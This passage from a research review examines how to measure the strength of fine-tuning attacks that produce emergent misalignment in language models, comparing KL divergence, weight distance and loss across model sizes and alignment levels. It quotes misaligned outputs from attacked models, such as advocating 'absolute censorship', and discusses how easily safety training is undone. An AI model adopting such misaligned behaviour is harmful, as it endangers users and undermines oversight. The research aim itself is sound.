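| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment in every case, but only 31% to 62% of the misbehaviour that the data taught directly. Each figure comes from a single run, although a 32-billion-weight model showed a similar pattern. Because the penalty limits divergence on training prompts, this result is the best evidence that such divergence is related to broad misalignment.

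The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues created algebra exercises in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy to between 30% and 38% on the three versions with swapped symbols, but with the penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%. A model can't learn that "+" means "×" while staying close to its old outputs. However, the penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. The KL penalty restrains any behavior that fine-tuning would teach and the original model would not have shown, including misalignment.

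A penalty on the distance between internal activations had almost no effect on misalignment. After the legal attack, for instance, 26.8% of general answers were misaligned with the penalty and 25.3% without it. A stronger penalty might have done more, but the result is consistent with *RL's Razor*, which found a weak link between activations and forgetting.

### The narrow solution and the general one

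Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, show that a model can fit harmful training data either by becoming misaligned in general or by learning to misbehave only on the subject of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning produces general misalignment, but adding a KL loss makes the model learn the narrow kind instead.

Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution reaches a lower loss and withstands disturbance better. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the work, it also needs a smaller change in the weights. As a measure of attack strength, weight distance would then rank the two models in the wrong order, because the more broadly misaligned model would have moved less. Loss would rank them correctly, because that model has the lower loss.

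A model with a low KL can still be close to becoming misaligned. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's team found that misalignment spread beyond the narrow subject after very little further training without the penalty. KL measures how far a model has already moved from the original, and two models that have moved equally far can differ in how easily a few more training steps would make them misaligned.

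Loss on the attack data also has a weakness, which is that it can't be relied on to predict broad misalignment once the attacker or a defender adds other data to the mix. In another defence, Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did. After the security attack, the defended model gave misaligned answers to 18.2% of questions on security, slightly more than the undefended model's 16.8%, but to only 1.3% of general questions, compared with 26.3%. The two models had learned the harmful task about equally well, so their loss on the harmful examples was probably similar too, although the researchers did not report it.

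### Matching the measure to the damage

Forward KL on the training prompts is the best-supported predictor of lost abilities. It reliably separates gentle training methods from harsh ones, but it is much less reliable at ranking supervised runs against each other. The evidence that it clearly predicts better than weight distance comes from a three-layer image network.

Training loss has the most direct evidence as a predictor of broad misalignment, as long as the model and dataset stay the same. Zhang and colleagues fitted misalignment to loss across many runs, and no study of KL has done the same. The exception is insecure code, where much of the damage may occur after the model has learned the task and the loss can barely fall further. KL might predict better there, because a model's answers can keep drifting from the original model's after it has fitted the data. The penalty experiments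 make KL a plausible predictor, but most of their comparisons tested only one penalty strength against none, which is too little to fit a curve relating KL to damage.

Weight distance is the weakest candidate for both kinds of damage. It can still show whether an attack changed the model at all.

The checkpoint-by-checkpoint comparison of loss and misalignment proposed above could answer most of this question for a single model. The experimenter would also need to record forgetting, weight distance, and KL on both training and neutral prompts, and take the same measurements for a control run. A good measure of attack strength doesn't have to distinguish the harmful run from its control, since both may push the model equally hard.

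## Does equal divergence mean equal attack strength when models differ in size or pretraining?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models of different sizes at the same KL divergence from their originals. Existing studies of model size have conflicting results, and they recorded little about how far each model moved from its original, so unequal attack strength could explain the conflict.

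### A size effect that depends on the largest models

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code, which ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. For reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90 over 12 models. They trained all the open-weight models with LoRA adapters of the same rank, for one pass through the same data. They set each model's learning rate using "established scaling heuristics" but do not list the rates. They also do not report KL divergence or how far the weights moved.

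Schreiber and Goldstein's result on insecure code depends on the four models with about 200 billion weights or more. Among the nine smaller models, the reported misalignment figures correlate with size at only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. They had to train one of the four large models, GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service, and its size is an outside estimate. They acknowledge that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 could be driving the correlation, and that differences between model families could be confounded with size.

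The available loss figures don't support the idea that the medical result comes from large models learning faster. After three steps, Qwen3-4B's loss had fallen by 49% of its total drop over the run, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is about 170 times larger. After four steps, this share seemed to depend more on model family than on size. It was 25% and 31% for two Llama models, 51% and 52% for two Qwen models, and 62% and 72% for two GPT-OSS models.

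These shares are relative to each run's own total, so when each model was halfway through its fall in loss, DeepSeek-V3.1 could still have moved much further from its original than Qwen3-4B had from its own.

### One recipe for eight models

Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate (0.00001) for every model and made one pass through each of 13 datasets, which included bad advice on medicine, law and finance, wrong mathematics, flattery and insecure code. The susceptibility score averages the rises in eight kinds of misbehaviour, each measured as a fraction of the largest rise possible for that model. For example, Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers about 70% of the time, so an average rise of 12 percentage points produced a deception score of 0.425.

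| Model | Weights (billions) | Susceptibility | Change in coherent answers (points) | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
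| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The correlation between size and susceptibility in these figures is about −0.06. Comparisons within a family are cleaner because the models share more of their training. The two Gemma-3 models tie, and Qwen3-32B scores slightly lower than Qwen3-8B. But according to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, Chua and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3 on medical data, with about 42% misalignment in Qwen3-32B and 0% to 9% in Qwen3-8B. Which of two models is more susceptible can therefore depend on the data, the training recipe and the test.

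Llama-3.3-70B is the only model in both main studies. Schreiber and Goldstein found no misalignment in it after training on insecure code, but it has the second-highest susceptibility in the table. The choice of data probably explains much of this difference. Domingues and colleagues also asked their models the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study, and the average rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code was zero. They couldn't test whether misalignment appears only above 200 billion weights, because they excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They argue that LoRA's effects on these models are hard to compare with its effects on ordinary ones. The largest open-weight models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study are mixture-of-experts models.

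Domingues and colleagues do not report KL divergence, weight distance or loss, but the last two columns of the table give some hint of how far each model moved. The fall in coherent answers correlates with susceptibility at about 0.73, largely because the two models at the bottom hardly changed on either measure. Fragile models might lose both coherence and alignment even when moved no further than the others, or the recipe might have moved some models further. Domingues and colleagues caution that coherence does not consistently track misalignment. Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but was only moderately misaligned.

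Fine-tuning seems to have barely changed Qwen3.8-27B, rather than changing it but leaving it aligned. Its coherence, capability and refusal rate all stayed almost exactly the same, which fits the researchers' suggestion that LoRA had less effect on this model.

### What the control fine-tunes add

Domingues and colleagues also trained a control for each attack, using the same prompts as the attack for 12 of the 13 datasets. The controls averaged a susceptibility score of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the attacks, so the harmful answers account for nearly all of the average damage.

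The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which scored 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control scored above 0.090. The secure-code control shares few prompts with the insecure-code attack, so this score may be partly due to training on code in general. Ministral also lost the most capability across the attacks. Both results suggest that it is unusually sensitive to fine-tuning, which may explain some of its lead in the table.

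However, controls do not make the attacks equally strong across models. If the recipe moves Ministral twice as far as Llama, it may do so whether the answers are harmful or harmless, and subtracting the control won't remove the harmful answers' larger effect on Ministral.

### A weak trend in the opposite direction

Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) covers models with 1 to 32 billion weights. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Dickson found that larger models were less misaligned, with a correlation of −0.63 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The test had 49.2% power, so it would miss a real effect of the assumed size about half the time.

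Schreiber and Goldstein reconcile this with their own result by proposing that misalignment is rare in all the models Dickson tested and becomes consistent only above 200 billion weights. The results could also differ because Dickson's recipe moved small models further than large ones, while theirs moved large models further. Their summary of Dickson's study gives no measure of movement that could help decide between these explanations.

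### How the same recipe can push models unequally

Domingues and colleagues trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each gradient so every trained weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. Suppose one output of a layer is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If every input is 1 and every weight rises by 0.00001, the output rises by 0.00001 × n, which is about 0.04 for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 0.08 for one with 8,192.

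The same learning rate can therefore change a wider layer's output more, which is one reason developers often lower the rate for larger models. In LoRA, this argument applies directly to only one of the two matrices, because the other has 32 inputs (the LoRA rank) however wide the layer is. Some changes also cancel out in practice. So it is unclear whether the single learning rate in the Domingues study favoured small or large models, or whether Schreiber and Goldstein's separate rates corrected for size too much or too little.

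Even the number of steps may have differed between models in the Domingues study. Each step used about 16,384 tokens. If the researchers counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer, a model whose tokenizer splits the same text into 25% more tokens would take about 25% more steps per pass through the data.

The two studies may also have scaled their adapters differently. Both set the rank to 32 and alpha, a scaling setting, to 64. Domingues and colleagues divided alpha by the square root of the rank, which multiplies the adapter's output by 11.3. The ordinary LoRA rule divides alpha by the rank itself, which would multiply the output by 2. Schreiber and Goldstein do not state which rule they used.

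### What one nat buys in a small and a large model

Matching KL would remove these differences in how far a recipe moves each model, but the same divergence could still affect the models' behaviour differently, for at least three reasons.

One is baseline entropy, which measures how spread out the original model's probabilities are. Suppose one model gives its preferred answer 99% of the time and another gives it 60% of the time. A forward KL of 0.081 nats is enough to lower the first figure to 89% and the second to 40%:

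0.99 × ln(0.99/0.89) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.11) ≈ 0.081

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ 0.081

The less certain model changes by 20 percentage points and the more certain one by 10. Larger models predict ordinary text better, so they may also be more certain of their answers. If so, one nat of divergence would correspond to a smaller change in a large model. The arithmetic is exact, but its connection to model size in attack studies is conjecture. A small and a large chat model may both refuse a harmful request 99% of the time, and then this difference would disappear on the prompts that matter most.

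The share of a model's capacity that an attack uses could also matter. Morris and colleagues estimate that models can memorise 3.6 bits per weight, which is about 450 megabytes for a model with 1 billion weights and 31,500 megabytes for one with 70 billion. A 10-megabyte attack file would take up 2.2% of the first model's capacity and 0.03% of the second's. The smaller model might have to overwrite more of its earlier learning to fit the same data, and so lose more on other prompts at an equal KL on the training prompts. The finding that larger models have wider safety basins is consistent with this, but it concerns random changes to the weights.

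This is also conjecture. LoRA weakens the argument because the new information has to fit in the adapter, however large the frozen model is. None of the size studies measured how much capacity an attack used.

Some experimental evidence supports the third reason, how far a change spreads to other prompts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an artificial language. Each prompt is a sequence of hidden steps, and each step has its own small grammar that turns it into tokens. A domain determines which steps can occur and in what order. A task determines which of those steps the model must return, and each task has an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version. In one task, the aligned answer is the last step and the misaligned answer is the first, though neither is harmful in itself.

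The researchers pretrained GPT-2-small, a model with about 124 million weights, from scratch on this language and trained it to give the aligned answers everywhere. They then trained it to give misaligned answers on one task in one domain and measured how often it gave them in other domains. Across six tasks, misalignment spread further when the model had learned the original task more accurately. The trend weakened but remained after they divided the spread by the misalignment in the domain where training took place. They suggest that a model handles a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in the others.

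Larger models usually learn tasks better, so the same mechanism could make attacks spread further in them. But Askin and colleagues tested only one model size in the artificial language, so extending the finding from well-learned tasks to larger models is conjecture.

If spread does increase with size, the choice of reference prompts determines whether it counts as susceptibility or as attack strength. Suppose two models both diverge by 5 nats on the attack's training prompts, but the small one diverges by 1 nat on neutral prompts and the large one by 2. If the experimenter measures the budget on training prompts, the attacks count as equally strong, and any damage from the extra spread counts as susceptibility. With a budget of 1 nat on neutral prompts, the experimenter would stop training the large model earlier, so the spread would count as attack strength.

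### Does more pretraining make alignment easier to undo?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when someone fine-tunes them again, a tendency it calls elasticity. Its theory treats a language model as a file compressor. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, so a worse compression rate on a dataset corresponds to a higher loss.

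The theory involves a large pretraining dataset D₁, a smaller alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised compression rates on the first two datasets, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, adding new data harms the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

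Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, and the smaller dataset corresponds to the weaker spring. In their analogy, dataset size multiplied by the change in KL between the model and the dataset is the same for every dataset. This KL measures the model's divergence from the data, as training loss does, not its divergence from the original model.

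The proof assumes the model has trained on all three datasets together, each weighted by its size, whereas a fine-tuning attack comes last and usually uses only its own data. The printed definition of the normalised rate also appears to have the wrong sign, because it makes a higher rate mean better compression, while Ji and colleagues interpret a higher rate as worse compression.

Even if the theorem holds, it only compares two datasets within one model. Suppose two models have the same alignment data, but one has 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data and the other 10,000 times as much. If the constant factor is 1, the alignment data accounts for 99.9% of the combined harm in the first model and 99.99% in the second. Under a budget that equalised the combined harm, both models would lose almost the same amount of alignment. The theorem doesn't show how much fine-tuning it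 would take to reach that budget in either model.

Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered performance quickly at first and then much more slowly once the model had returned towards its pretraining behaviour. They report that elasticity, which they define by how little data is needed to undo alignment, increased with model size and the amount of pretraining data. This somewhat supports the view that a given attack dataset does more harm to a larger model. But a model that learns quickly from any data can also appear more elastic by this definition, so their finding is compatible with equal damage at equal KL.

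### When pretraining contains the misaligned behaviour

The content of pretraining data may matter as well as the amount. Askin and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data that contained the misaligned answers from 32.5% to 100%, using a second version of their artificial language with 10 domains and 12 tasks. They then aligned each model and attacked it on one task in one domain, as before.

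On the easiest task, the mix made little difference, and the misalignment rate in other domains stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7% to 15%, and its ratio to the rate in the attacked domain rose from 0.20 to 0.37. These figures imply that the rate in the attacked domain rose only from about 35% to 41%, so the attack's greater success on its own task explains only a small part of the increase in other domains.

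This is the most direct evidence that pretraining changes how far an attack spreads, because the experimenters controlled the pretraining. It comes from one small model and an artificial task, and the effect was absent on the easiest task. Askin and colleagues did not report the KL divergence of the attacked models from their aligned originals, so the attacked models may have diverged by different amounts.

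Pretraining could also make the same KL budget allow a stronger attack on some models than on others, if alignment training leaves more of the old behaviour in them. Suppose one aligned model gives the misaligned answer 1% of the time and another gives it 5% of the time. Raising the rate to 40% takes a forward KL of 0.46 nats in the first model and 0.33 in the second. With a budget of 0.33 nats each, the second could reach 40% but the first only about 32%, even though both would be equally far from their originals.

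## Does equal divergence mean equal attack strength when models differ in alignment training?

Alignment training changes how confidently a model refuses harmful requests, and KL divergence depends on that confidence. Take a single choice, to refuse or to comply. Model A refuses 99% of the time, while model B, which had less alignment training, refuses 80% of the time. Bringing A down to 50% takes 0.64 nats of forward KL, as in the earlier "Sure" example. Bringing B there takes much less:

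0.80 × ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.50) ≈ 0.19 nats

If an experimenter allows both models a divergence of 0.19 nats, B falls to 50% but A falls only to about 79%. Which model is damaged more depends on how the experimenter measures damage.

| Damage at 0.19 nats | Model A | Model B | Worse hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal rate (percentage points) | 20 | 30 | B |
| Growth in compliance rate | 21-fold | 2.5-fold | A |
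| Fall in log-odds of refusing | 3.3 | 1.4 | A |

The log-odds of refusal are the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to compliances. For A, they start at ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 and end at ln(0.79/0.21) = 1.3. Percentage points are suited to studying how many harmful requests a model will answer, but log-odds are closer to what training adjusts, because a language model computes a score for each possible token, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores.

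Reverse KL widens the gap between the models. Bringing A to 50% refusal then takes 1.61 nats, compared with 0.22 for B. At 0.22 nats, A would still refuse about 87% of the time.

### Protection, or a property of the formula?

A's extra 0.45 nats can be read as the protection that alignment training gives. An attacker has to change A's answers more than B's to reach the same refusal rate, and matching on KL shows this difference. This reading makes sense if divergence actually limits the attacker. For example, a company might compare every customer's fine-tuned model with the original and reject any that had drifted too far. A malicious customer would then get less compliance from A than from B.

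The opposing view is that KL favours confident models by construction, because the formula contains only the refusal rates before and after the attack. Suppose ten harmful examples bring A down to 50%, while another model that also refuses 99% of the time needs 10,000. Both have a KL of 0.64 nats, so the figure doesn't measure how well either model's alignment training resists an attack. The same arithmetic would apply to a model that was 99% sure of the capital of France. This objection is hard to answer in a study of susceptibility if the budget is measured on safety prompts.

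But at equal KL, the confident model is damaged less only if damage is measured in percentage points. If the attack on B also lowered its log-odds of refusal by 3.3, B would refuse 13% of the time and the forward KL would be 1.15 nats. An equal KL budget stops the attack on B long before that point, so A loses more on the log-odds scale.

Neutral prompts avoid the effect of the refusal rate, but they don't fully solve the problem, because alignment training also makes models more certain about ordinary answers. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) both study this with the branching factor, which is e raised to the model's average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. In the refusal example, the branching factor is 1.06 for A and 1.65 for B. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment*, alignment training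 typically divides the branching factor by 2 to 5 over a whole answer, and by as much as 10 at the start (for instance, from 12 to 1.2).

The size of the effect also depends on the kind of alignment training. In the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, an open model, *LLM Probability Concentration* attributes a 42.3% drop to supervised fine-tuning and a 20.5% drop to preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. In the 13-billion-weight version, preference training accounted for the larger drop (25.6% versus 14.9%). The same KL budget can therefore allow more change in behaviour in one "aligned" model than in another, even on requests for a recipe.

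### Total and direct effects

Another problem would remain even if one nat meant the same thing in every model. The experimenter measures divergence after the attack, when alignment training may already have influenced it.

Suppose a developer makes two versions of a model, one with light and one with heavy alignment training, and an experimenter attacks both with the same recipe. Heavy alignment training could reduce the final misbehaviour along two causal paths:

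- Alignment training → smaller divergence → less misbehaviour. The attack moves the heavily aligned version less far from its original.
- Alignment training → less misbehaviour at the same divergence. The attack moves both versions equally far, but more of the change in the heavily aligned version is harmless.

The total effect of alignment training is the difference in misbehaviour between models fine-tuned with the same recipe, whether or not that difference arises through divergence. The direct effect is the difference that remains when the experimenter holds divergence fixed.

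Suppose the attack moves the lightly aligned version by 4 nats and the heavily aligned one by 2, and each nat adds 5 percentage points of misbehaviour in either version. The final rates are 20% and 10%, so the total effect of heavier alignment training is a 10-point reduction. If the experimenter instead matches the two on divergence, using the checkpoint at which the lightly aligned version had moved 2 nats, both rates are 10% and the direct effect is zero. The matched comparison therefore leaves out the entire benefit of heavier alignment training, which halved the misbehaviour caused by the attack.

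Statisticians call divergence a post-treatment variable here because the treatment, alignment training, can change it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the rule of thumb against conditioning on such variables to work from 1957 and 1984. It explains that comparing groups with the same value of the variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) says that adjusting for post-treatment variables is "almost always a bad idea". When the variable lies on the path from treatment to outcome, adjusting for it blocks that path and leaves what the book calls a controlled direct effect.

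The direct effect of alignment training can still be the right thing to measure. Researchers compare models at equal divergence to remove differences in learning speed. If one model learns faster because it is larger, removing that difference helps isolate the effect of alignment training. But if a model learns the attack more slowly because of its alignment training, removing the difference discards part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. Researchers can't tell from the divergence figure which case applies, because it is the same in both.

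### How matching can create a false difference

Matching can also make alignment training appear harmful when it has no effect. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* gives a medical example in which an aggressive treatment makes end-stage kidney disease less common but doesn't change any patient's risk of a heart attack. Yet among patients who develop the disease, heart attack rates differ by 6 percentage points between the treated and untreated groups, because the treatment changed which patients are being compared. Those who develop the disease despite treatment may, for example, have been frailer from the start.

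The same thing can happen with attacked models. Suppose two of four models learn quickly and two learn slowly, for reasons unrelated to alignment. After the attack, the quick learners give misaligned answers 20% of the time and the slow learners 10%, however much alignment training they had. The only effect of heavy alignment training in this example is to halve the distance the attack moves a model.

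| | Light alignment training | Heavy alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 4 nats, 20% misaligned | 2 nats, 20% misaligned |
| Slow learner | 2 nats, 10% misaligned | 1 nat, 10% misaligned |

An experimenter who matches finished runs by divergence will pair the two models at 2 nats. The heavily aligned one is misaligned twice as often because the two models learn at different speeds. Alignment training had no effect on the damage, but this comparison makes it seem to have doubled it. This error is called collider bias, and it arises because alignment training and learning speed both affect divergence, the variable the experimenter matched.

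*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) formally separates the two problems for linear models. Part of the bias relative to the total effect comes from blocking the path through the post-treatment variable, and the rest comes from unintended mechanisms such as this one. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that this second kind of bias arises even in randomised trials if the post-treatment variable shares causes with the outcome. According to the paper, researchers can still recover certain effects if the mechanism by which the treatment changes the variable is independent of the mechanisms involving the outcome's other causes. For fine-tuning attacks, that would mean that whatever makes an aligned model hard to move is unrelated to anything else that makes models misbehave, which nobody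 has shown.

Stopping every run at the same budget is safer than picking matched pairs from finished runs, because all four models stay in the comparison. But a heavily aligned model may never reach the budget, and dropping it brings back the selection problem. Models that are hard to move also receive more training before they stop. If that extra training does damage that the KL measurement misses, the experimenter will blame the damage on alignment training.

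### Four pretraining mixes, one attack

Most comparisons of differently aligned models use public releases that also differ in size, architecture and data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, avoided this by pretraining four models themselves, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varying only what the pretraining text had to say about AI. They then put each base model through thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. These are the results on the scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources:

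| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices by the base model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety examples in the first stage. With a system prompt specifying a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data had added text about well-behaved AI.

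Tice and colleagues attacked the four post-trained models by training rank-32 LoRA adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports. Every dataset made every model misaligned. Misalignment rates varied, but no pretraining mix did consistently better than the others. After the financial attack, the model that was initially best aligned answered a question about ruling the world by recommending "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity".

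Tice and colleagues used the same attack recipe on all four models but did not match how far each model moved, and they give no KL, weight distance or loss for the attacks. The result is therefore evidence about the recipe's total effect, and it suggests that a large difference in starting alignment gave no dependable protection. The models share their size, architecture and post-training, so the usual reasons for one recipe to move models by different amounts mostly don't apply. But the best-aligned model might still have moved less than the others and misbehaved more per nat of KL, or the reverse, with the two effects cancelling out. Each pretraining mix also had only one run, so chance differences between runs could hide a modest benefit from better starting alignment.

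In a second test, the same group fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and each model roughly kept the alignment it had after post-training. The researchers regard this as evidence against the claim by Ji and colleagues that further training pulls models back towards their pretraining behaviour. Although this was a lot of training in tokens, the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions before post-training, so they may hardly have changed. Without a figure for divergence, it is hard to say how demanding a test of the claim this was.

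### Do better-aligned models fall further?

Schreiber and Goldstein report that models with higher alignment scores before the attack lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 (p = 0.002). Controlling for model size left the correlation unchanged. They take this as a sign that the attack erodes existing alignment.

A model's starting alignment did not predict the gap between its insecure-code version and its secure-code control (correlation −0.15, p = 0.50). If well-aligned models were especially vulnerable to harmful data, that gap should be larger for them. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that such models may instead be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, and that insecure code adds a roughly constant amount of harm beyond that.

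The correlation of −0.60 may not even show that much. Its sign suggests that it relates each model's starting score to its change in score. If so, the starting score is part of both quantities. Even if the final scores were unrelated to the starting scores, and both varied equally from model to model, the correlation between starting score and change would be −0.71. High-scoring models have further to fall, and chance errors in the starting scores also make the correlation more negative. The pattern disappears in the gap between attack and control, which doesn't contain the starting score.

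The sample is also smaller than the p-value implies. A correlation of −0.60 with p = 0.002 corresponds to about 23 data points, which matches the number of training runs. The study therefore seems to have treated repeated runs of the same model as independent, even though they share a starting point. Some of these models were base models, so "better aligned" partly means "had any alignment training at all".

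This comparison did not hold divergence equal either. Well-aligned models could have lost more alignment because they diverged further from their original versions, because each nat of divergence reduced their alignment more, or because they started with more alignment.

An experiment by Ji and colleagues leaves less room for other explanations, because they controlled the amount of alignment training directly. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe conversations, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Copies trained on more safe data started with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower than the rest. Their higher starting scores can't explain why they ended up lower. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

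Ji and colleagues matched the amount of unsafe data, though, not how far the attack moved each copy. A model that has already trained on 10,000 conversations in one format may learn the next few hundred faster, whether they are safe or unsafe. In that case, the same attack would have moved the copies with more safe data further, and a comparison at equal KL might show no difference between them.

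### Removing safety training altogether

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers attacked both the ordinary GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. The helpful-only version scored 7% on their misalignment measure before the attack, mainly because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, the two versions were misaligned to a similar degree.

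Reinforcement learning produced a different result. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If one model starts out giving bad answers that earn a reward in 20% of its attempts and another in 1%, the first initially has 20 times as many rewarded answers to learn from.

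In this case, safety training would protect the model by making it harder to change, and matching on KL removes that protection from the comparison. An experimenter who kept training the safety-trained o3-mini until it had diverged as far as the helpful-only one could find them equally misaligned and conclude that safety training had done nothing, even though it would have made the attack slower and more expensive.

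The comparison already matches the models partly on incoherence, which is measured after the attack. Later checkpoints gave more incoherent answers, so the researchers evaluated the last checkpoint with less than 5% incoherence (and less than 15% on a looser definition). If safety training made o3-mini become incoherent sooner, this rule would have selected an earlier checkpoint for the safety-trained version, making safety training look more protective than it was. The supervised comparison used the same datasets for both versions but did not equalise how far each diverged from its original model.

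Refusal training may also be the wrong kind of alignment to examine. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, its score on their alignment test fell from 91.8% to 77.0%, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell only from 99.0% to 98.1%. The forward KL between those two refusal rates is about 0.003 nats. A model can therefore give hostile answers to open questions while refusing harmful requests almost as reliably as before, so its confidence in refusing is weak evidence of how well it will hold up against this sort of attack.

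### The aligned model or its base?

If attacks mainly undo alignment training, it might seem more natural to measure the attacked model's divergence from its pretrained base than from the aligned original.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that emergent misalignment is a return to the base model's behaviour. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after training on insecure code. The base and insecure-code versions gave similar probabilities to a supplied answer about wishing to kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-tuned version gave it a much lower probability. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned version strongly favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their probability more widely, over words that included "control" and "erase".

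These are illustrations, although Giordani says that the pattern holds across datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested whether attacks return a model to its base by comparing scores question by question, and found a much looser relationship. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the average harmlessness scores of all seven attacked models differed significantly from those of their base models. On 1,414 everyday questions, the scores of three out of five models did. The correlation between base and attacked models' scores on each question averaged about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. If attacks simply returned a model to its base, different harmful datasets would also produce nearly the same score on each question, and they did not.

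The four models in *Alignment Pretraining* also pose a problem for the idea that attacks return a model to its base. The base of one model chose the misaligned option only 9% of the time. Returning to that base should have left the model mostly well behaved, yet every attack raised its misalignment substantially. At least in that case, the model learned something from the attacks that its base did not already do.

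Distance from the base also works poorly as a unit. Suppose that A's base model refuses 30% of harmful requests. As an attack drives A's refusal rate down, forward KL from the aligned original keeps growing, but forward KL from the base shrinks to zero and then grows again:

| A's refusal rate | KL from the aligned original (nats) | KL from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (before the attack) | 0 | 2.62 |
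| 50% | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 1.14 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.22 | 0.15 |

A moderate attack and a severe one can therefore lie equally far from the base. Matching on divergence also risks matching on the outcome. If A and B share a base and both still refuse more often than it does, an equal distance from the base on the choice between refusing and complying means an equal refusal rate.

The aligned original is a better reference for attack strength than the base model, even with the confidence problem, because divergence from it starts at zero and measures only what the attack changed. It is also more often available. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model don't always release its base, and when developers mix alignment data into pretraining, there is no version from before alignment.

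The base model is more useful for describing how much alignment training each model had received before anyone attacked it. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), the aligned model writes an answer, always choosing its most likely token, and the researchers check how highly the base model would have ranked each token. A token outside the base model's top three counts as shifted. The share of shifted tokens measures how far alignment training changed a model's answers. This measure is more informative than a label such as "instruction-tuned", and a later attack can't affect it.

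## How can a study compare models without relying on one unit?

Nobody has shown that a nat of divergence, a given weight distance or a given fall in loss means the same in two different models. An experimenter can still record all three measures throughout each attack and check whether they rank the models in the same order. A study can also add up the data and computing time each attack uses, or limit how much general ability the attacked model may lose, instead of measuring how far the model moves from the original.

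### A protocol with several units

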